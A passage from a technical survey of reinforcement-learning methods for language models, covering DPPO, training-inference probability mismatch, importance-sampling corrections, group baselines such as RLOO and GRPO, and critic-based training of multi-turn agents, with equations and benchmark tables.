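$$D_{\text{TV}}=\frac12\sum_a\big|\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\mu(a\mid s)\big|=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[|\rho(a)-1|\big]$$

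PPO checks $|\rho-1|$ for the one token that the policy happened to sample, which is a very noisy estimate of this average.

Their method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), limits the change in probability directly. It blocks a token's gradient when the update would move the ratio further from 1 and the probability has already changed by more than a threshold $\delta$:

$$\big|\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\mu(y_t\mid s_t)\big|>\delta$$

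This approach tracks only the sampled token and groups all the others together, so it needs no extra memory. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens did no better.

| Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | PPO, $\epsilon=0.2$ | DPPO, $\delta=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | Clips | Allows |
| 0.001 | 0.0013 | 1.3 | Clips | Allows |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.19 | Allows | Allows, but no further |
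| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | Allows | Blocks |

### Evidence for DPPO

The tokens that PPO clips are often useful. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the most frequently clipped tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols, and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since". When Qi's team removed the clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the policy later lost its variety and its reward dropped.

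The team then compared DPPO with GRPO, which uses PPO's clipping, in five larger settings with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster and ended with higher AIME scores in all five, and GRPO collapsed in one. DPPO also worked with a reward model. At step 150, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DPPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, compared with 77.1% for GRPO. By step 450 the reward had risen further but AlpacaEval scores had fallen, so DPPO did not prevent reward over-optimisation.

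The case that DPPO frees rare tokens is stronger than the case that it restrains large changes to common ones. Most of the larger runs that used the rule above set $\delta$ to 0.2. PPO's lower limit allows a token with probability $p$ to fall by $0.2p$, which is never more than 0.2, so in these runs DPPO was at least as permissive as PPO for every falling token. It was also looser for nearly every rising token. A variant based on KL divergence does restrain common tokens, stopping a fall from 0.99 at about 0.92, and it performed about equally well. The gain in speed therefore probably comes from freeing rare tokens, while the gain in stability remains unexplained.

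All these comparisons used group baselines. The evidence from training with a critic comes from Qi and colleagues' BPCO experiments, in which PPO's reward collapsed on the small test set but DPPO's did not.

Later work has proposed refinements. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes DPPO for applying the same threshold at every position in a response. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) questions whether the sampled token's ratio shows which way an update will move the whole distribution.

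### Why the training data are off-policy

Data are off-policy when they come from a policy other than the one being trained. One cause is reusing a batch for several updates, which the clipped objective was designed to handle.

Another is asynchronous generation. In a synchronous system, the trainer waits for the slowest response to finish. An asynchronous system keeps generating while the trainer works, so responses arrive from older versions of the policy. A long agent task may contain text from several versions. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates staleness that builds up while a response is being written from staleness that builds up while the response waits for the trainer, because the two need different remedies.

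The generation and training programs also compute different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights, because they add numbers in different orders and round the results differently. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can send the token to a different subnetwork.

These small errors can ruin a run by themselves. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a generation program whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compares it with the standard program, vLLM. The test used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and plain REINFORCE with one update per batch. With vLLM, the training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, while with exact matching it reached 0.753.

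Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that bears on critics. At any point in a response, the average update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat A]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]+\text{Cov}_\mu\big(\hat A,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big)$$

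The covariance carries the information about which tokens led to reward. The other part, called drift, is zero when the two programs compute the same probabilities. When the probabilities differ and the average advantage is positive, drift moves the policy towards the generator's slightly wrong ones. The new weights then go back to the generator, and the error compounds.

Drift also disappears if the average advantage is zero at every point in the response, as it would be with an exact critic. Using a group average as the baseline makes it zero only at the start, since later prefixes are better or worse than the prompt's average. Real critics track progress within a response poorly, so they probably remove only part of the drift. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which needs no critic. When the generator's weights were rounded to lower precision,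 this method matched or beat corrections based on probability ratios in models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters.

### Importance correction and masking

The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.02 and the trainer gives it 0.1, the exact weight is 5. Truncation at 2 would reduce the weight to 2, while masking outside a band from 0.5 to 2 would set it to 0, removing the token's effect on the policy.

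Applied to single tokens, the exact weight corrects the choice of each token given the text before it, but a few extreme values can make the gradient very noisy. Truncation and masking reduce the noise and add some bias. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the options on three mixture-of-experts models trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs:

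| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncation at a fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Masking outside a fixed band | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Truncation adjusted for confidence | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |
| 16-bit format with finer precision (FP16) | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |

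The confidence-adjusted method from Yu's team caps the weight at $1+2.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token. The cap falls from 2.15 at $p=0.5$ to 1.02 at $p=0.99$ because a ratio of 1.5 is unremarkable for an uncertain token but indicates serious disagreement for a confident one. On the first model, masking and the adjusted cap gained more than 3 points. On the other two, the ranking is uncertain because all the results were within 2 points of one another and the standard deviation between runs was 0.3 to 1.1 points.

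Fixed truncation has also done poorly in other experiments. Qi and colleagues found in the DPPO experiments that it made training collapse sooner, probably because it mostly weakens the gradient of rare tokens. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that truncation and masking sometimes only postpone a collapse. Truncation did work in the experiments with exact matching when combined with a rule that discarded whole responses with too much accumulated disagreement, and the results came close to those of the run without any mismatch.

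A more direct remedy is to reduce the mismatch itself by switching from BF16, the 16-bit number format most training uses, to FP16, which is more precise. The next number after 1 is about 1.001 in FP16, compared with about 1.008 in BF16. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) reports that the switch made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. On the 1,460 solvable problems later used to develop BPCO, GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% training accuracy and then collapsed. With token-level truncation it reached 82% before collapsing, while masking whole responses kept training stable and reached 95%. FP16 reached 99% and raised the best AIME 2024 score from 34% to 39%.

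FP16 made almost no difference in Yu's comparison, but Qi, Liu and colleagues saw gains, including on a mixture-of-experts model. Run length may explain the difference. If drift accumulates, a short run on easy problems could end before the mismatch does much damage. FP16 also covers a narrower range of numbers, which could cause overflow in very large models.

### Recorded or recomputed probabilities

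The old probabilities in PPO's ratio can come from the trainer, as in step 4, or from the generator's record. Using the record avoids a pass over every response and reduces training compute by about a quarter. Qi and colleagues also found it safer, because when they changed a stable DPPO run to measure its limit from recomputed probabilities, the mismatch grew and the run collapsed.

However, using the recorded probabilities is not enough. In a GRPO test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports a training reward of about 0.93 when the trainer and generator matched exactly, but the reward fell to about 0.4 with recorded probabilities and nearly to zero with recomputed ones. With recorded probabilities, the trainer still computes the gradient from its own version of the policy, so an update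 may not have the intended effect in the generator. In a short check, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from their advantage.

The opposite choice may be better for stale data. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), a method for training web agents, splits the ratio into one factor for the rollout's age and another for the change made during the current update, and clips only the second. If it clipped the whole ratio, an old rollout could exceed the limit before the update begins. The DPPO test used fresh batches with four updates each, so it doesn't show which choice is better for rollouts that are many updates old.

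### Stale advantages

Correcting a token's weight doesn't change its advantage, which depends on how the old policy finished the response. Suppose the old policy often made an arithmetic mistake after a certain good step, and the current policy no longer does. The good step still has a low return in the old rollouts.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, correct both. Their policy update masks tokens whose ratio lies outside a band, a rule taken from the single-rollout method SAO. Their advantage weights each later residual by its own ratio, clipped to a range $\bar\rho$ around 1:

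$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}\lambda^{\,j-t}\,\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j$$

The correction reduces the weight of residuals that follow tokens the current policy would rarely write. The critic also trains on the corrected returns, and its training still includes masked tokens. The method needs a critic, because a group baseline provides no residuals to reweight.

All the runs in this comparison were asynchronous:

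| Method | Mathematics with tools, 4B policy | Answering questions by search, 3B policy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a separate correction | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| Masking only | 48.1% | 40.8% |
| Masking and corrected advantages | 50.3% | 44.6% |
| Best other method tested | 48.3% | 41.8% |

In the search task, the run that used only masking deteriorated sharply late in training, while the full method stayed stable. The AIME 2025 score was about the same whether rollouts were 8 or 64 updates old. A step in the mathematics task took 239 seconds, compared with 411 for synchronous PPO, and the correction preserved nearly all the speed of asynchronous training.

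The two corrections need tuning together, because a narrow band for the mask worked best with a wide range for the residual weights, and vice versa. Hu and colleagues still found many settings that worked well, and used the same pair for both tasks.

### Memory for the four models

A trained parameter typically takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages kept by the optimiser. A frozen parameter takes only its 2-byte weight. For models with 8 billion parameters each, this gives:

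| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 128 GB |
| Critic | 16 | 128 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 16 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 16 GB |
| Total | | 288 GB |

The generator's copy of the policy adds 16 GB, and the intermediate results of each pass take up more memory. Training with a verifier and no KL penalty doesn't require the two frozen models, and the critic then accounts for half of the remaining 256 GB.

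Sharing one body between the policy and the critic saves almost 128 GB of memory, but their objectives then interfere with each other. A smaller, separate critic avoids this interference and saves nearly as much, since 1.7 billion parameters need only about 27 GB.

Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, save more memory. If an adapter has 1% as many parameters as the model, an 8-billion-parameter policy needs 16 GB for the frozen weights and about 1.3 GB for the adapter. Switching the adapter off recovers the starting model, so the reference model needs no separate copy. The option in Hugging Face's trainer applies an adapter only to the policy, which would bring the total to about 161 GB, most of it for the critic. If the critic used a second adapter on the same frozen weights, the total would be about 35 GB, including the reward model. Adapters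 don't remove the numerical mismatch, though. In the FP16 experiments, a BF16 training run with an adapter collapsed after about 600 steps.

Offloading moves a model to ordinary computer memory while it is idle. NVIDIA's software keeps the critic on the GPUs only while it predicts values or trains. If only one trained model is on the GPUs at a time, peak model storage falls from 288 GB to about 128 GB, but each transfer takes time. Dividing the weights, gradients and optimiser data among GPUs reduces the amount each GPU stores but not the total. Spread evenly over eight GPUs, the four models take 36 GB on each.

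## Policy-gradient methods without a critic

In the example with four 8-billion-parameter models, removing the critic cuts memory from 288 GB to 160 GB. The policy gradient still needs a baseline. Methods without a critic get it from earlier rewards or from other responses to the same prompt. They normally use the whole final reward, as PPO does at $\lambda=1$, and give every token in a response the same advantage.

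### Four replacements for the critic

The cheapest replacement is a running average. REINFORCE can subtract the average of all the rewards seen so far in training:

$$b=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}R_s$$

Using the average reward across prompts as the baseline requires only one response per prompt and almost no memory, but the baseline is the same for easy and hard prompts. If the average is 0.6, a correct answer with reward 1 has an advantage of 0.4 whether the policy solves that problem 5% or 95% of the time. The true advantage is 0.95 at a 5% success rate and 0.05 at a 95% success rate.

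Self-critical training, which began in image captioning, compares each response with the policy's own greedy response $\bar y$, the one it writes by picking the most likely token at every step. ReMax applies the same baseline to human feedback. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives its advantage as

$$\hat A=r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)$$

ReMax uses the reward of a greedy response as its baseline. The greedy response doesn't depend on the sampled one, so the gradient stays unbiased. But with a verifier, the baseline can only be 0 or 1, which is a crude estimate of the pass rate. ReMax also has to generate the greedy response, which it uses only for comparison.

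REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) makes fuller use of its samples. The policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

$$\hat A_i=R_i-b_i,\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

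$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other three, which is 0 for the correct response and 1/3 for each wrong one. For GRPO, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$.

| Baseline | Advantage of the correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
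|---|---|---|
| Running average of 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Greedy response, if wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy response, if correct | 0 | −1 |
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |
| Group mean, no division | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Without the division, GRPO's advantages are exactly three quarters of RLOO's. This holds for any rewards, because the group's total reward is $R_i+(K-1)b_i$:

$$R_i-\bar R=R_i-\frac{R_i+(K-1)\,b_i}{K}=\frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

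The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. This only shrinks the gradient by a constant factor, which a higher learning rate can offset.

Lambert explains that RLOO subtracts a response's total KL penalty from its reward, so all the tokens in the response share the penalty, whereas GRPO keeps the penalty in the loss.

### What the division changes

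Dividing by the standard deviation does more than rescale the gradient, because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of the $K$ responses are correct, the update without division is

$$\frac{k}{K}\Big(1-\frac{k}{K}\Big)\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for correct and wrong responses. GRPO replaces the factor in front with its square root. In a group of eight with four correct responses, the factor rises from 0.25 to 0.5. With one correct response, it rises from 0.11 to 0.33. The lopsided group had 44% of the even group's weight before the division and has 66% after it.

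With large groups, GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average pass rate $p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. An extra percentage point of success thus counts more than twice as much on a very hard or very easy prompt as on one with a 50% pass rate.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this effect a difficulty bias and remove the division in their corrected method, Dr. GRPO. The effect is a bias if the goal is average accuracy, but a developer who cares most about hard problems may want it. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own adjustable chance of success. GRPO improved the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation is only weak evidence about language models, because real prompts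 share one network and can interfere with one another.

Small groups weaken GRPO's extra emphasis on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 5%, a group of eight responses produces on average 54% of the gradient that GRPO produces with very large groups. Reaching 95% of the large-group gradient takes 69 responses per group, compared with 11 at a pass rate of 50%. RLOO's gradient is correct on average for any group size, though it is noisier in small groups.

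### Length bias

GRPO also divides each response's loss by the number of tokens in the response. In the example, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, so the penalty per token is 0.0058 for a wrong response of 100 tokens and 0.00058 for one of 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. Among correct responses, the division favours short ones.

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH with each method. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter without reducing accuracy.

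Methods with a critic can have the same fault. Liu's team found the division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations it checked, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero. This division may have caused some of the growth in response length that researchers took as a sign of better reasoning.

### The case for dropping the critic

Two papers argued for dropping the critic in February 2024, a year before most developers did so. One of them, *DeepSeekMath*, argued that a critic is usually about as large as the policy, and that accurate values for the other tokens are hard to learn when only the last token receives a reward. It also argued that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which learn from comparisons. Its method, GRPO, used 64 responses per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

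Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that fine-tuning a language model involves little of the gradient noise that a critic is meant to reduce. Researchers developed actor-critic methods for policies that start from random weights, where gradients are extremely noisy. An SFT model, however, already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, which is 0.01 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.5 when $p = 0.5$. Most tokens therefore add little noise, and it makes no sense to accept bias from a critic to reduce it further.

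They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences about dialogue, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The policy earned more reward at higher values of $\lambda$. PPO's clipping also proved unnecessary, since it affected less than 5% of the loss on average and removing it slightly improved the results.

The main comparison used GPT-4 to judge each method's responses against reference responses:

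| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Critic as baseline only ($\lambda=1$) | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The second and third rows are the strongest evidence against using a critic, because a second large network did no better as a baseline than a running average. RLOO's lead is harder to interpret because RLOO also generated more responses per prompt.

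PPO's low scores probably reflect a failed setup as well as the method. Its dialogue responses with Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses per prompt. Yuan's team later saw the same kind of collapse in long reasoning and largely prevented it with value pretraining. The PPO and RLOO experiments predate that and other repairs to critics. They also covered only short texts, with a limit of 512 tokens in supervised and reward-model training. The argument that relies on a strong starting policy is weaker for a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, where many more uncertain tokens add noise.

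### Costs of a group baseline

A group baseline requires several responses per prompt, and enlarging the group soon brings little benefit. For a pass rate of 50%, *Le Critique* gives the standard error of RLOO's baseline as 0.19 with eight responses and 0.13 with sixteen. This lowers the variance of each advantage by only about 7%, because most of that variance comes from the response's own reward. If the batch size is fixed, doubling the group also halves the number of different prompts in the batch.

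Another drawback is that groups with uniform rewards provide no learning signal. Bay and Yearick calculated that, with eight responses per problem, 44% of groups would have uniform rewards on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded pass rates.

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups whose rewards are all the same, which distorts the baselines of those that remain. For example, if the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the groups of four with mixed rewards have an average reward of 0.29, so the problem looks easier than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this error and shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales it without removing it. However, the discarded groups would have contributed zero gradient, so leaving them out makes the average update larger but doesn't change the balance between prompts.

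Every response in a group also has to wait for the slowest one. If 5% of responses run very long, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one, and a group of sixteen has a 56% chance. In asynchronous training, the finished responses grow stale while they wait.

The remaining drawback is coarse credit assignment, since rewarding a correct response reinforces its mistakes along with its good steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that avoids this with a process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step. The algorithm normalises these scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from steps that end at or after it. This restores finer credit assignment but requires another model and labels for individual steps.

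### Why training works without a critic

These methods do surprisingly well on long responses, given such coarse credit. As a possible explanation, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that the backward pass, which computes how each weight affects the loss, already carries some of the information a critic would provide.

The argument starts from an idealised model in which the state $s_t$ is a list of continuous numbers and the final reward $R$ changes smoothly with it. The backward pass then computes $\partial R/\partial s_t$, the effect of a small change in the state on the reward. Its average is the slope of the value function:

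$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_t}\,\Big|\,s_t\Big]=\frac{\partial V(s_t)}{\partial s_t}$$

Real tokens are discrete, so the gradient cannot pass backwards through the choice of a token. But when a transformer predicts a later token, its attention layers read the hidden states of earlier ones, so the gradient from the later token flows back to those states. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the part of the gradient lost at each step by a constant times $\sqrt{H_t/\log|\mathcal V|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution and $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens, the square root is about 0.1 at an entropy of 0.1 nats and 0.3 at 1 nat. The bound is therefore smallest when the policy is nearly certain, as a pretrained model often is.

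The hypothesis predicts that reinforcement learning helps most when this signal is strong and the model can still improve by favouring its better responses. Asadulaev's team tested this on 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D), and the reward was the probability of the correct label. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was about 0.60.

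This test provides little evidence about long responses, because the answer is a single token and credit never has to be assigned over thousands of tokens. The reward was also a smooth function of the model's outputs, unlike a verifier's. Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't show that a critic would add nothing, because the backward pass works the same way when a critic supplies the advantages.

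Asadulaev and colleagues mention a rival explanation that GRPO's group comparison implicitly computes something like a value. They object that plain REINFORCE also works well on language models, so the group comparison can't be the whole explanation.

Tests of real critics suggest a simpler explanation, that critic-free training succeeds partly because the available critics were poor. The critic that Chen's team tested did hardly better than a group average on new problems, so dropping one like it loses little. More samples can also make up for a group baseline's errors in assigning credit.

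### TETHER: weighting the group and the critic

If the critic's quality is uncertain, the algorithm can measure it during training. TETHER, the second method in *Le Critique*, mixes RLOO's baseline $b_i$ with the critic's prediction at each token:

$$b_{i,t}=(1-\rho)\,b_i+\rho\,V(s_{i,t})$$

At $\rho=0$ this is RLOO, and at $\rho=1$ it is an ordinary critic. After each batch, the algorithm finds the weight that would have predicted the observed rewards best. This is a least-squares problem with one unknown, so it has a direct solution:

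$$\hat\rho=\frac{\sum_{i,t}(R_i-b_i)\,(V(s_{i,t})-b_i)}{\sum_{i,t}(V(s_{i,t})-b_i)^2}$$

The weight in use starts at 0 and moves 5% of the way towards $\hat\rho$ after each batch. If $\hat\rho$ stayed at 0.8, the weight would reach about 0.51 after 20 batches. Each batch uses a weight computed only from earlier batches, because fitting the weight to the batch's own rewards would make the baseline depend on the responses it is used to evaluate and bias the gradient.

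In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, suppose the critic predicts 0.1 after a mistake in a wrong response. RLOO's baseline for that response is 0.33, so at $\rho=0.5$ the mixed baseline is about 0.22. The tokens after the mistake get an advantage of −0.22 instead of −0.33, since the response was already likely to fail. TETHER can also learn from groups whose rewards are all equal. If every response is correct, each token's advantage is $\rho\,(1-V(s_{i,t}))$, which is positive wherever the critic predicts less than 1.

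*Le Critique* compares TETHER with a group average and an ordinary critic on Reasoning Gym, CodeIO, Sudoku and MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. On MiniF2F, the policy had up to three attempts at each proof, with feedback from the proof checker between attempts. TETHER earned more reward than the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It earned more than the group average on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, the same on CodeIO, and less on Sudoku.

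The Sudoku result is odd because the critic ended with its greatest weight on that task. The researchers suspect that the ordinary critic was inaccurate early on and hindered the policy's learning, even though it later predicted well. Starting from the group average avoids much of this harm.

These results, like those for privileged critics, are training rewards from two or three runs each. TETHER also has to both train a critic and wait for a whole group. It makes most sense for a developer who already generates groups and wants to add a critic with little risk.

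### VIMPO: values implied by the policy

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, obtain token-level advantages without training a second network. They start from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. Applied to a single token, with the penalties on later tokens left out, the formula is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

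Taking logarithms gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})=Q(s,a)-\beta\log Z(s)$. Averaging both sides over the policy's choices gives $\beta\,\text{KL}(s)=V(s)-\beta\log Z(s)$. The difference between the two equations no longer contains $Z$:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}-\beta\,\text{KL}(s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=A(s,a)$$

For the best policy, the advantage of a token can thus be read off from how much its probability differs from the reference model's. The advantages in a response add up to $R-V(x)$. VIMPO trains the current policy to satisfy this condition, with the group's average reward in place of $V(x)$:

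$$\mathcal L_V=\frac12\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta\,\text{KL}(s_t)\Big)-(R-\bar R)\Big]^2$$

The algorithm treats the KL term as a constant when computing the gradient. A second part of the loss uses the bracketed quantity as each token's advantage in a PPO-style update.

At the start, the policy equals the reference model and the sum is zero. The gradient of $\mathcal L_V$ is then $-\beta(R-\bar R)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so gradient descent on this loss follows the ordinary policy gradient with a group-mean baseline. Finer credit assignment has to come from the PPO-style part, which contains no reward of its own. That part tends to reinforce tokens whose probability has already risen relative to the reference model. This can speed up learning if the earlier changes were right, but it could amplify wrong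 ones.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 54,400 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. VIMPO averaged 39.5% on four benchmarks and GRPO averaged 37.4%, with the largest gain on AIME 2025, from 17.6% to 20.8%. In a separate test, they flipped 25% of the rewards at random. After 200 steps, VIMPO scored 35.9% and GRPO 32.2%. Kang's team suggests that VIMPO is less affected by wrong rewards because its PPO-style update doesn't scale directly with each response's reward. Without that update, the policy learned more slowly but stayed much closer to the reference model.

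These results come from one run per setting, and Kang and colleagues tuned VIMPO's two extra coefficients but no GRPO-specific settings. VIMPO also needs a reference model, which many reasoning recipes have dropped, and it uses the full next-token distributions of both models to compute the KL term. Kang and colleagues did not compare VIMPO with a well-tuned PPO or VAPO, so it remains unknown whether its implied values can match those of a good critic.

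## Actor-critic training of multi-turn agents

In a multi-turn task, the policy writes a command, a program runs it, and the output is added to the text before the policy writes the next command. One attempt can take hundreds of turns and an hour or more, and the reward usually comes only at the end. Tool output becomes part of the state, but its tokens are left out of the loss because the policy didn't write them.

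Tool output also adds noise to the critic's one-step residuals. This noise is absent within a single response, where each token leads to exactly one next state, but after a command the next state depends on what the tool returns. Suppose a shopping agent always opens a certain product page, and the item is in stock half the time. The agent's chance of success is 0.9 if the item is in stock and 0.1 if not, so the value before opening the page is 0.5. The residual is then 0.4 or −0.4, although the agent's choice was neither better nor worse than usual. These residuals average to zero over many rollouts.

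### Waiting for the slowest rollout

With a group baseline, no advantage can be computed until every rollout in the group has finished. Suppose seven rollouts finish after 10 minutes and the eighth takes an hour. A synchronous system leaves most of its hardware idle for the other 50 minutes. An asynchronous system can work on other prompts in the meantime, but if the trainer updates the policy every five minutes, the seven finished rollouts are ten updates older by the time it trains on them.

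*Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this cost on eight GPUs with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Training ran for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with 128 rollouts per step. GRPO used eight rollouts for each of 16 prompts, while a critic-based method used one rollout for each of 128 prompts. A hybrid method started with a group of rollouts per prompt and later switched to one.

| Method | GPUs for training + generation | Single-turn mathematics | Mathematics with Python |
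|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 + 4 | 51.5 hours | 48.7 hours |
| GRPO | 2 + 6 | 36.4 hours | 39.6 hours |
| Critic, single rollouts | 4 + 4 | 31.8 hours | 35.5 hours |
| Groups, then single rollouts | 4 + 4 | 28.9 hours | 33.1 hours |

The critic shared the training GPUs with the policy, so these times include training the critic. On single-turn mathematics, GRPO's responses became the longest, which explains some of its extra time. With Python, the critic-based method ended with the longest responses but still took less time than GRPO.

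GRPO also trained on the stalest data. The hybrid's staleness fell sharply when it switched to single rollouts. Its critic had been training since the first step, so the improvement came from no longer waiting for groups.

### SAO: one rollout per prompt

SAO, which Hou and colleagues published in July 2026, sends each rollout to the trainer as soon as it finishes. They report using it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. SAO samples only one rollout per prompt, so the baseline has to come from a critic, and much of the method aims to make that critic reliable.

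The critic gets two updates for every policy update, at five times the policy's learning rate, so it can keep up with the changing policy. In early experiments, the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mainly in its attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. Hou's team froze those layers and trained the expert layers. They also pretrained the critic on a large set of rollouts, which they consider essential.

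Stale data needs a separate remedy. The generators receive new weights while a rollout is in progress, so one rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. Recomputing each token's old probability would mean storing all those versions. SAO instead uses the probability that the generator recorded, and multiplies the token's gradient by

$$f(\rho_t)=\begin{cases}\rho_t&\text{if }1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}<\rho_t<1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

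where $\rho_t$ is the current probability divided by the recorded one. The band runs from 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and from 0.2 to 4 for coding. PPO would keep the gradient of a good token whose ratio had fallen to 0.1, in order to push its probability back up. SAO drops it, because a ratio that extreme suggests the rollout is no longer a good guide to the current policy.

### GAE across tool outputs

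SAO computes advantages only at the tokens that the policy wrote. If $u_1<u_2<\dots<u_M$ are the positions of those tokens, then

$$\delta_{u_j}=r_{u_j}+V(s_{u_{j+1}})-V(s_{u_j}),\qquad \hat A_{u_j}=\delta_{u_j}+\lambda\hat A_{u_{j+1}}$$

The first token of the next turn thus directly follows the last token of a command. If the critic predicts 0.5 before the end of a command and 0.8 once the policy has the output, the residual is 0.3. The calculation does not use the critic's predictions at positions inside the output.

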